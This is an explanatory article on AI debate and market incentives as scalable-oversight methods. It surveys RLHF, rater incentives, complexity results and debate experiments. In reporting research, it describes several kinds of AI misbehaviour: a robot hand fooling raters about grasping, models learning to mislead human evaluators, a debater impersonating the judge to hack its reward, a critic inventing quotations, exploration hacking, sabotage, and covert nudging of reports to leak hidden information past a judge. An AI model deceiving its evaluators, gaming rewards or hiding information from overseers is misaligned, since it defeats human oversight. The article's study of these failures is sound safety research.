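# AI debate as a training method, and market incentives for the people who rate AI

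## Why training on human judgments creates two incentive problems

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI models on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer themselves. Two models argue before a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge sides with. Other proposals have the same aim but use prices, so that a model earns its reward by moving a forecast or by selling information to someone who has a decision to make. Both approaches respond to a weakness in the usual way of training a chatbot, which rewards answers that people approve of even when those answers are wrong.

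### How a comparison becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number called a reward for each attempt, and shifts toward whatever earned more. For a board game a programmer can write the reward down (a win counts 1, a loss 0). Nobody has a formula for a graceful backflip or a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by learning the reward from people, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It runs three processes side by side:

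1. The model in training acts and produces samples of behavior.
2. A rater, meaning a person whose judgments serve as a training signal, looks at two samples and picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the samples that raters pick. Those scores are the reward that the first model learns to maximize.

A formula connects scores to picks. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two samples, then

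P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either sample. If A leads by one point, the rater picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, much as chess ratings summarize who tends to beat whom. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one pick in ten is random, because raters make mistakes even when one sample is plainly better.

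The reward model is meant to save human time. Raters in these experiments watched clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to compare each pair. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation, and the reward model graded the practice that no human saw.

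With a chatbot, the two samples are two responses to the same prompt. Developers now combine human judgments with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. But people are still involved. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) reported from leaked documents that humans were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

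### Rewarded for seeming right

The reward model predicts what a rater will prefer, not whether an answer is true, so a false answer that raters like scores higher than a true one that they do not. Calling this an "incentive" for the model means only that training strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded, and does not require the model to have anything like an intention to deceive.

In an early case, a robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object. According to OpenAI, it instead hovered between the object and the camera, so that raters thought it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. A similar problem occurred at a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update to the GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said one likely cause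 was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Those users were customers showing what they liked, though, and paid raters instructed to look for errors might have resisted the flattery better.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people who did have such instructions. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three setups, while correctness barely changed. Raters also made more errors. In one story setup, they misjudged 42.9% of outputs from before the training and 58.5% of those from after it, more than they would have by guessing at random.

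The training run had serious faults, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the reward model never received the stories. The model in training received only a short opening piece, which was too little to settle the answer in roughly 86–88% of cases, so in those cases it could learn only to sound right. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model with room for them, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. Their rerun covered one setup and used no human raters. It also doesn't explain why the newer model, which learned little when the stories were cut short again, still did not reproduce the original result. This work therefore doesn't establish how large the effect is in well-built training. Chandna and colleagues accept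 that the incentive exists and point out that it has already appeared in products tuned on user feedback.

The corrected run also suggests that the incentive to seem right does harm when the evaluator can't see the story, because reward then no longer depends on being right. When the evaluator can see the story, being right is an effective way to seem right.

### Tasks a rater cannot check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed debate, gives the example of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long in a field the human has never studied. Suppose a model produces such a proof and one lemma is wrong. A rater with an afternoon to check it can see whether the proof looks orderly and sounds confident, but can't find the faulty lemma and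 might not recognize the mistake if someone pointed to it. If asked to choose between two such proofs, the rater will still pick one, and the reward model will learn from that choice exactly as it would from a competent one.

Most people can't program a backflip, but they can recognize one, which is all RLHF requires. The proof is different because people can't recognize a correct one either.

Giving the rater an AI assistant can help, but the rater then has to know when to believe it. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, described this problem in fact-checking. An assistant can raise raters' average accuracy but, when it is wrong, make them less accurate than they would be alone.

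In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) try to measure how strongly a training scheme favors the truth. They compare the reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer with the reward it gets for arguing for the false one. If the judge (the rater, or a model standing in for one) believes the truthful argument with probability 0.8 and the lie with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. At zero, the model gets the same reward for lying as for honesty. They tested a simplified version of RLHF, in which the judge hears one argument for one answer, on 100 school mathematics questions with a small language model as judge. On a close variant of this measure, it did no better than a judge who ignored the model's arguments. The test was small and the judge was weak, but the result fits the worry that training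 on human judgments may not favor the truth.

Economists call the same difficulty information asymmetry, meaning that one side of an exchange knows relevant facts that the other does not. George Akerlof's classic example, from 1970, is the market for used cars. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a bad one, a "lemon", $2,000, and that half the cars are lemons. Sellers know which cars are lemons but buyers can't tell, so buyers offer no more than the average value, $6,000. Owners of good cars, who want at least $8,000, withdraw. Buyers notice that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $2,000. Good cars go unsold even though buyers would have paid $8,000 for a car they knew was good.

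Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, treat scalable oversight as the same problem. The model is the better-informed seller, the rater is the buyer, and the rater's approval is the price, which reflects only what the rater can see. In a used-car market, owners can do little to change their cars, so honest sellers leave. Training makes the problem worse because it keeps adjusting the model toward whatever the rater approves.

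### What the rater gains

The discussion so far has assumed that raters do their best and get fooled, but they are also people doing a job. Some earn by the task and others by the hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. Pay by the task rewards speed and pay by the hour rewards longer hours, but neither by itself depends on whether a judgment was right. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the working conditions it covers.

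*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who either takes care or flips a coin on each pair of outputs. Taking care requires effort, and the company can't observe it. The paper predicts that without monitoring, raters will drift toward random labels, more from tiredness than bad intent. Monitoring is also harder here than in, say, labeling photographs. Two careful people may prefer different answers, so there is often no ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of the rater, to score them against. The finished model's performance also reveals little about any one rater, since it depends on many people's labels and becomes known late.

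Under this model, coin-flipping shrinks the gap between two answers' scores. Suppose raters prefer answer A nine times in ten when they are careful, but take care on only half the pairs and flip a coin on the rest. A then wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of comparisons, and the gap in the reward model falls from about 2.2 points to 0.85. The better answer still scores higher, and a company can partly compensate for this kind of carelessness by buying more labels.

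Dishonest reports can push the training signal in a particular direction. A rater may care how the model answers a political question, for instance, and Liu and colleagues cite research on raters who misreport their preferences to pull the result toward their own interests. Quality control can also give raters a reason to misreport. If an employer compares a rater's labels with an expert's, a rater who disagrees with the expert does better to guess the expert's answer than to give an honest one.

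Even bonuses for accuracy can reward raters for overstating their confidence. Wen and colleagues could pay for accuracy because they already knew which programs worked. A rater who reported full confidence earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, while a rater who reported 50% earned $2. A rater with no idea which verdict was right could therefore expect $5 by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. The scheme was meant to discourage noncommittal answers, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating the reported confidence as true probabilities.

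### Two problems that need separate remedies

The model's incentive problem can occur without the rater's, and vice versa. An honest, careful rater judging the enormous proof still rewards whichever version is more convincing. A bored rater could work out in a minute which of two answers to an arithmetic question is right, but clicks at random instead. Fixing one problem may do little to fix the other. For the story questions in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, yet the trained model's answers still misled them. The faults in the training run don't change this result, because they concern how the model came to produce misleading answers, not how people judged them.

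The two problems can also sustain each other. Suppose raters skim and the model produces answers that are polished but not reliably accurate. A rater who starts reading closely does more work for the same pay, and a model that gives up some polish for accuracy loses approval from raters who skim. This is an equilibrium in the game theory sense, because neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, but the result is bad for anyone who relies on the model.

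Getting out of such a position means changing the rewards. For raters, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) devised payments that make honest reporting an equilibrium, so that a rater who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study bonuses that depend on a checked sample of the work. Debate changes the models' rewards. It is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues worry at length about whether human judges are too biased, or understand too little, to judge debates well, but they don't ask what a judge gains by deciding carefully.

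Debate mainly addresses the model's incentive and assumes that the judge acts in good faith. Advocates of some market proposals say that prices can correct the rater's incentive as well.

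## How a debate is played and turned into a reward

The literature calls the two debaters Alice and Bob, and Irving and colleagues set out their game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to raise its chance of winning.

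The judge needs a rule for picking the winner, which can be as simple as choosing whoever "said the most useful true thing". When a question involves more material than a person can take in, such as an enormous photograph of the sky or the whole internet, the debaters show the judge small pieces of it. These pieces have to be genuine, because argument alone can't settle some questions of fact, such as whether a covered coin landed heads.

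One model normally plays both Alice and Bob. This is self-play, the method that made the program AlphaZero superhuman at Go and chess. It keeps the opponents evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. It also gives both sides practice at the right level, since each has to improve whenever the other does. Irving and colleagues worry that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Both sides might become honest, lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, and then find that lying wins debates again.

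The debate is needed only for training. Afterwards, a user who asks a question gets the answer from step 2, and nobody has to run the rest of the debate. The hope is that a model that has learned to open with answers that survive attack will keep giving them when no opponent will challenge them.

As in RLHF, a reward model can learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates. Irving and colleagues expect the reward model can be weaker than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. But debaters trained this way will exploit the reward model's mistakes as readily as a human judge's.

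### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would side with Bob at first. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. That puts Alaska ahead, until Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they see no further statement that would change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali at the start and of Alaska a moment later.

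A human adviser would have covered much more, including the beaches, the Alaskan summer, the month, and the case for Hawaii. These points, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies form a huge tree, and the debate follows one path through it. One path can be enough because each debater picks the strongest reply available. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so her defeat on the passport is evidence that her other objections would have failed too. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players provides a lot of evidence about it, and a novice can count the score. This inference depends on the players' skill. When debaters are weak, a point may go unanswered just because nobody thought of the answer.

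This explains a rule that would seem perverse in ordinary conversation. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best destination of all, because Bali beat Alaska and she should have opened with Hawaii. If the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, a debate of two statements is enough to teach debaters to open with the best one, since any other opening loses to a better reply.

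The debaters choose what to argue. Bob chose Bali himself, and both debaters could instead argue for Alaska and compete to give the better reasons. In a courtroom or a school debate, by contrast, someone often has to defend the weaker side. Irving and colleagues want debaters to have this choice because a debater that has to defend a false answer earns its reward by fooling the judge.

### Why lying might be the harder job

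The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They are optimistic because a liar has to keep a story consistent with all the surrounding facts, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

In an informal test with people, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and each debater could reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the photograph shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain that, and eventually the dispute comes down to one pixel, which Alice reveals. Players who knew the game found it extremely hard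 to lie successfully.

If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formalized this hope by saying that a debate design promotes truth if the correct answer always wins when both sides play their best. In their model, only the two debaters are players. The judge is part of the rules, so the model leaves out what the judge stands to gain.

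### From P to PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, so it can be used to measure how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fixed procedure H that reads a question q and any statements about it, then returns true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can be arbitrarily powerful.

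The table uses two symbols from logic: ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| As many as a polynomial allows | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

With no statements, the judge can settle only the problems that H solves alone. With one statement, Alice can offer a solution that the judge could never have found but can check, as when a rater recognizes a good backflip. The third row adds an opponent, Bob, so Alice needs a statement x that wins whatever reply y he makes. Each ∃ is a turn on which Alice needs one good move, and each ∀ is a turn on which she must still be able to win after any move Bob makes. Allowing more turns extends the solvable problems to PSPACE, the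 class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because mathematicians already knew that formulas with alternating ∃ and ∀ express exactly the problems in PSPACE.

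Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. There are six primes from 1 to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves, and since the true counts are four and two, at least one of her numbers must be false. Say she claims four and three. Bob disputes the upper half, 9–16. Alice divides her three into one prime in 9–12, which is right, and two in 13–16, which is wrong. Bob disputes the count for 13–16. Alice now claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and Bob disputes the count for 15–16. Alice has to name a prime in that range, so she says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

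Four halvings reduced sixteen numbers to one. A debate over how many primes there are up to 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers, would take a hundred halvings. The judge would add two numbers in each round and test whether one number is prime at the end. The fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for the full count needs on the order of 10^15 steps. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could not have won, because every half he could dispute would have contained exactly as many primes as she said.

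### What the theorem takes for granted

Optimal play is a large assumption. In the prime example, Alice has to know the counts and Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the theorem gives them both unlimited computing power to find out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxed this assumption with a protocol in which the debater arguing for the correct answer expects the larger payoff even with limited computing time. Limits on computing also allow obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither the judge nor an honest debater can efficiently locate. Later protocols try to address this problem, including those in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). The 2026 protocol makes honesty the best strategy on each individual question.

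The judge has to apply H correctly every time. H is free of the errors that a human judge can make from tiredness, misreading or prior belief. It also suits the problem of counting primes, because the total is the sum of the counts for smaller ranges. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and the judge needs only arithmetic to see this. The merits of Bali are harder to break into parts in this way.

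The debate must also be long enough. Kovařík and Carey show why with a simple model in which debaters can only reveal true facts, one at a time. Suppose the question is whether an even number of ten hidden coins show heads. Until the judge has seen all ten, the chance that the number is even is still 50%. If each debater gets five statements, an honest debater can reveal only five coins, and the opponent can use its turns on irrelevant facts, such as the weather. With ten statements each, the honest debater can reveal all the coins alone. In general, a debate of this kind finds the truth if each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts. For questions too big for the time available, Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by admitting ignorance. The debater would have to defend the claim that the question can't be settled, because otherwise admitting ignorance would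 win every debate.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect practical learning methods to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem removes one possible objection, that a weak judge must limit what debate can achieve.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The 2018 paper included one experiment, on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The debaters' extra information stood in for greater intelligence. One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, so they couldn't choose sides, but the result was easy to measure. They took turns revealing pixels from the written strokes, four or six in total. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the debater arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones.

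The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. When debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any succeeded, so these scores aren't the result of an easy choice between two options.

These results depend on the liar having to name a false digit before the first pixel and stick to it. In a second version, the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The honest side's score then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A liar who can change stories has many more ways to win, which is a good reason to have debaters state their answers at the start. The lies that succeeded mostly involved 8 and 9. For instance, a 5 could pass for an 8 because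 the honest debater could show only ink, not where ink was missing.

In this experiment, a search program with full access to the judge chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations, and the debaters did not learn. The experiment therefore approximates optimal play against a fixed judge in a very small game. It does not show whether training would produce such play.

### Training the debaters

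In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model at Google DeepMind through self-play. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes it. About half of each batch of training examples goes to each role. A weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is correct, voting eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

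In a comparison run without Bob, the same model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her solutions. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

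In early runs Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. The researchers had to penalize critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, and they think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

Unlike in the 2018 game, Bob can't agree with Alice and compete on reasons, because he earns more only when the judge votes against her. The standard prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode it, and late in the run he rarely conceded. Some of his objections exposed real gaps, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge further, he invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply to him made that judge more reliable. Alice's answers improved even though Bob didn't become honest, which supports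 debate as a way to get better answers more than it supports the hope that both debaters will be truthful. The task and judge were also convenient, since mathematics has definite answers and no person judged these debates. Tests with human judges have had mixed results.

### From a good debater to a safe system

Suppose training does go well. A developer would still have to explain why a model that wins debates is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what that explanation would require. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps twelve hours, sends out a paper, and then has its environment reset. The danger they consider in most detail is sabotage, such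 as faked results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, so neither could do much better with a different strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

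The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, both copies of a model might hold back a kind of counterargument that they "prefer" humans not to hear, even though either copy would gain by using it. Buhl and colleagues suggest some checks, such as freezing Alice and training Bob further to see whether he finds much better attacks, but they say they don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where the work was done, posted a version online, and a critic argued in a comment that a complete solution to exploration hacking would be almost as hard as the alignment problem.

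For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary one that explores every branch of the tree and has people judge each one. The developer must show that a real debate reaches nearly the same result and that the imaginary one would reach the truth. Both could fail. A debater might define a term differently on different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. The human judgments must also be free of large systematic errors. Random errors should average out over many debates, but a bias that most raters share would not.

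The third claim relies on continuing to debate the agent's answers and actions during use, while the developer retrains the model at regular intervals under the same rewards. The fourth depends partly on the number of bad actions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset and 1% are bad, the developer should expect about ten bad actions. The argument therefore requires that even ten actions chosen by a malicious expert couldn't produce a convincing false paper. It also requires that the agent can't coordinate across resets or interfere with the retraining. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a strong case along these lines with current techniques.

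### What an honest transcript can carry

Even a model that satisfied the second claim perfectly would still have choices to make, because many questions have more than one correct answer and most correct answers can be defended honestly in more than one way. UK AISI's *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post, gives the example of an AI that advises on which experiments to run. Its advice might all be sound, yet systematically leave out something the researchers have overlooked.

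The post proposes another zero-sum game as a remedy. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some outputs "evil", and Alice then produces an output. If the test flags it, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good output that passes. Since Alice doesn't know the test, her best strategy is to choose at random among the good outputs, which leaves no pattern that could serve a hidden aim. The initial goal is only to bring the chance of a bad output down to one half. A commenter objected that Bob could pick tests that flag harmless outputs, which might push a well-behaved model into bad behavior half the time. The reply was that most high-scoring outputs are probably harmless, so choosing among them at random would seldom produce a bad one.

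Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, apply the same concern to the debate itself. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the bridge is in fact unsafe. Alice can prove this in several ways. If she also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, she can choose the evidence that points toward neglect. She wins with a correct answer and true statements, and the judge also comes to believe that poor maintenance is to blame, which nobody debated.

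Holland and colleagues measure the effect using the doubly-efficient protocol. Alice reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and Bob can challenge any report that looks wrong. The judge tolerates small errors, because honest estimates have them too. Alice can therefore nudge every report slightly upward if some hidden fact is true and slightly downward if it is false. A small enough nudge hardly affects her chance of winning. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to the square of the nudge times the number of steps, until it reveals the hidden fact. If Alice halves the nudge, the leak takes four times as many steps.

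The largest nudge for which the verdict is proven safe is only 1/2,400. At that size, ignoring a constant factor, a full leak takes about six million steps, so the result is a proof of concept about very long computations. The bridge example doesn't need a long computation, because choosing which evidence to present can convey a great deal at once, but the theorem doesn't measure that kind of influence.

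Holland and colleagues also suggest a partial defense that lets Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. Honest errors go in both directions and tend to cancel, so a steady nudge shows up in the average. A window of 100 steps can expose a nudge about ten times smaller than a check on a single step can. When Alice's claim is true, she still wins at least 60% of the time if she reports honestly, but less than 1% of the time if she keeps nudging by more than the window allows. The judge has to do more checking, and the guarantee covers only a nudge that is always in the same direction.

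## What debate requires of the judge, and arguments too long to check

The PSPACE theorem assumes a judge that applies a fixed procedure without error. A real judge is a person following instructions, and training reinforces whatever those instructions lead the person to reward. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward the most useful true statement, or a justified admission of ignorance. In *Writeup*, an account of experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues add that a debater should lose if the judge sees convincing evidence that it lied.

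These instructions can conflict. Suppose Alice, arguing for a vacation in Alaska, understates the airfare and Bob catches her. Alaska may still be the better choice, in which case the judge should side with Alice to get a good vacation but with Bob to train debaters not to lie.

### Judging the answer or judging the play

*How should AI debate be judged?* (Abram Demski, 2020) examines this conflict using debates about the sum of a long list of numbers. The judge can add only two numbers at a time. The hope is that a debater who says the total is 91 will break that claim into smaller ones, as in the debate about primes, first claiming that half the list adds up to 50 and the other half to 41.

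A judge who votes for the likelier answer gives debaters little reason to do this. Early in training, both debaters often say false things, so the judge has no more reason to believe 50 and 41 than 91. Late in training, the debater who answers first is nearly always right, so the judge sides with that debater whatever the other one says. Demski then considered a rule under which the first debater to say something recognizably false loses. The safest move under that rule is to say "92" and refuse to explain, because every supporting number gives the opponent something to attack.

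Paul Christiano, a coauthor of the original proposal, replied that the judge should take account of the time left. If no time is left, the judge makes a best guess. Otherwise, the judge assumes that a debater could have defended any statement the opponent chose not to challenge. A total with an unchallenged explanation therefore beats a total with no explanation. If the opponent challenges one of the halves, the debaters argue about that half alone, and the result decides the debate. Christiano accepted that the assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss errors they could have exposed, and that nobody yet knew how much a judge could infer from an unchallenged claim.

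Demski also pointed out that if the second debater has to give a different answer, the judge can guess that the second answer is worse. Developers could hide the order from the judge. They could also assign sides on yes-or-no questions, as Vanessa Kosoy suggested in the discussion, but then one debater has to defend a falsehood.

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. The judge then only has to detect a lie, which is easier than weighing two whole arguments. The assumption fails when both debaters lie, but honesty is still the best strategy as long as it beats every kind of lying. But it may be hard to learn, because a debater might get no credit for lying less. A commenter thought the debater would get some credit, since the more blatant liar usually gets caught first.

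*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post from late 2020, splits the judge's verdict into smaller ones. After each turn, the judge assumes that nobody will refute the new statement and decides whether it defeats the previous one. If it does, the speaker gains one point and the opponent loses two. Suppose one AI recommends spending a found $100 bill on a kitten, and the other objects that the owner's next apartment might not allow pets. The second AI gains a point for the objection, but if the first then refutes it, the second loses two points and ends up one behind where it started. An objection is therefore worth making only if the opponent has less than a 50% chance of refuting it.

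### Judges with beliefs and aims of their own

Even clear instructions may not overcome belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right. Many people accept "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", although the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers, since dogs also need water. In a debate, this bias could lead the judge to reject a true answer because it is unwelcome, and training would then teach both debaters to open with a more comfortable false one.

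Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found a related problem among 106 British freelancers who judged two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Their confidence in the answer rose even when it was wrong. One participant explained accepting a wrong answer by writing, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". Debate might help this person, since an opponent's job is to supply the missing reasoning. But Recchia and colleagues didn't test a debate with several turns. In a preliminary test with a weaker model, people who read one argument for each side did no better than the model alone.

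A judge can also have a good reason to ignore the question. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, a 2021 post, describes extremely capable debaters debating the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob presents a workable plan for reducing the risk of human extinction and argues that a vote for him will train the system to produce more such plans. A judge who cares about consequences may well vote for Bob.

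One reader objected that the judge could vote for 4 and use Bob's plan anyway. That removes the reason to reward this particular plan, but the judge may still want to encourage future ones. If judges keep voting this way, developers can no longer steer training by choosing the questions. Bob can also choose from many more topics to try to mislead the judge about. Multiple-choice answers would mostly solve the problem, but they would rule out answers such as "your question rests on a mistake". The post is a thought experiment. Its author was over 99% confident about optimal play, but only 70% confident that the problem has no trivial fix and that developers can't safely ignore it.

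### When people played the debaters

Barnes and colleagues asked people who knew physics well to debate puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The researchers aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript.

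In the early debates, online workers rushed, and even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters were unreliable. The team later screened judges with a reasoning test and a physics quiz. It kept people who reasoned well but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the puzzles would still be hard for them.

Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with questions of their own, so the team added structure. In each round, both sides make two to four short claims and object to each other's. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. The next round concerns a single contested objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

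Narrowing the debate made ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning avoided the latest objection, and the honest debater had too few words to explain the switch.

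The remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If several copies agree that "iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

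In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class of problems, NEXP. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues let them replay a round, and also proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. They found cross-examination promising in several examples, but worried that it rewards debaters for being unpredictable to their opponents while staying consistent with their own copies, and that the resulting game may have no equilibrium.

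### Making debaters pay to continue

A liar can also use up the debate's time with a circular argument. Suppose Alice says a bridge is safe because its inspector is reliable, the inspector is reliable because her employer checks her work, and the employer's checks are sound because the bridges it approves, including this one, are safe. Alice can keep asking to discuss the next step, and each step sounds like progress. If the circle is longer than the debate, the judge never sees that the argument returns to its starting point.

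In 2020 the OpenAI team added a rule that debaters must give up a small part of their score to pursue a disputed claim. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing. If only one is, it chooses where the debate goes next. If both are, one is selected at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends. The judge doesn't trust a disputed claim unless someone has supported it.

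Suppose a debater loses one point for each extra round it uses and gains ten for winning. An honest debater that needs three extra rounds to reach something the judge can verify finishes seven points ahead. Alice can extend her circular argument for eight rounds and still reach nothing the judge can verify, so she loses eight points. Her opponent only has to offer a different answer and let her continue, without finding the circle or giving up any points. If she doesn't use the extra rounds, her claim stays unsupported and the judge ignores it. The deduction must be small, because a large one would also discourage honest debaters whose arguments take many rounds.

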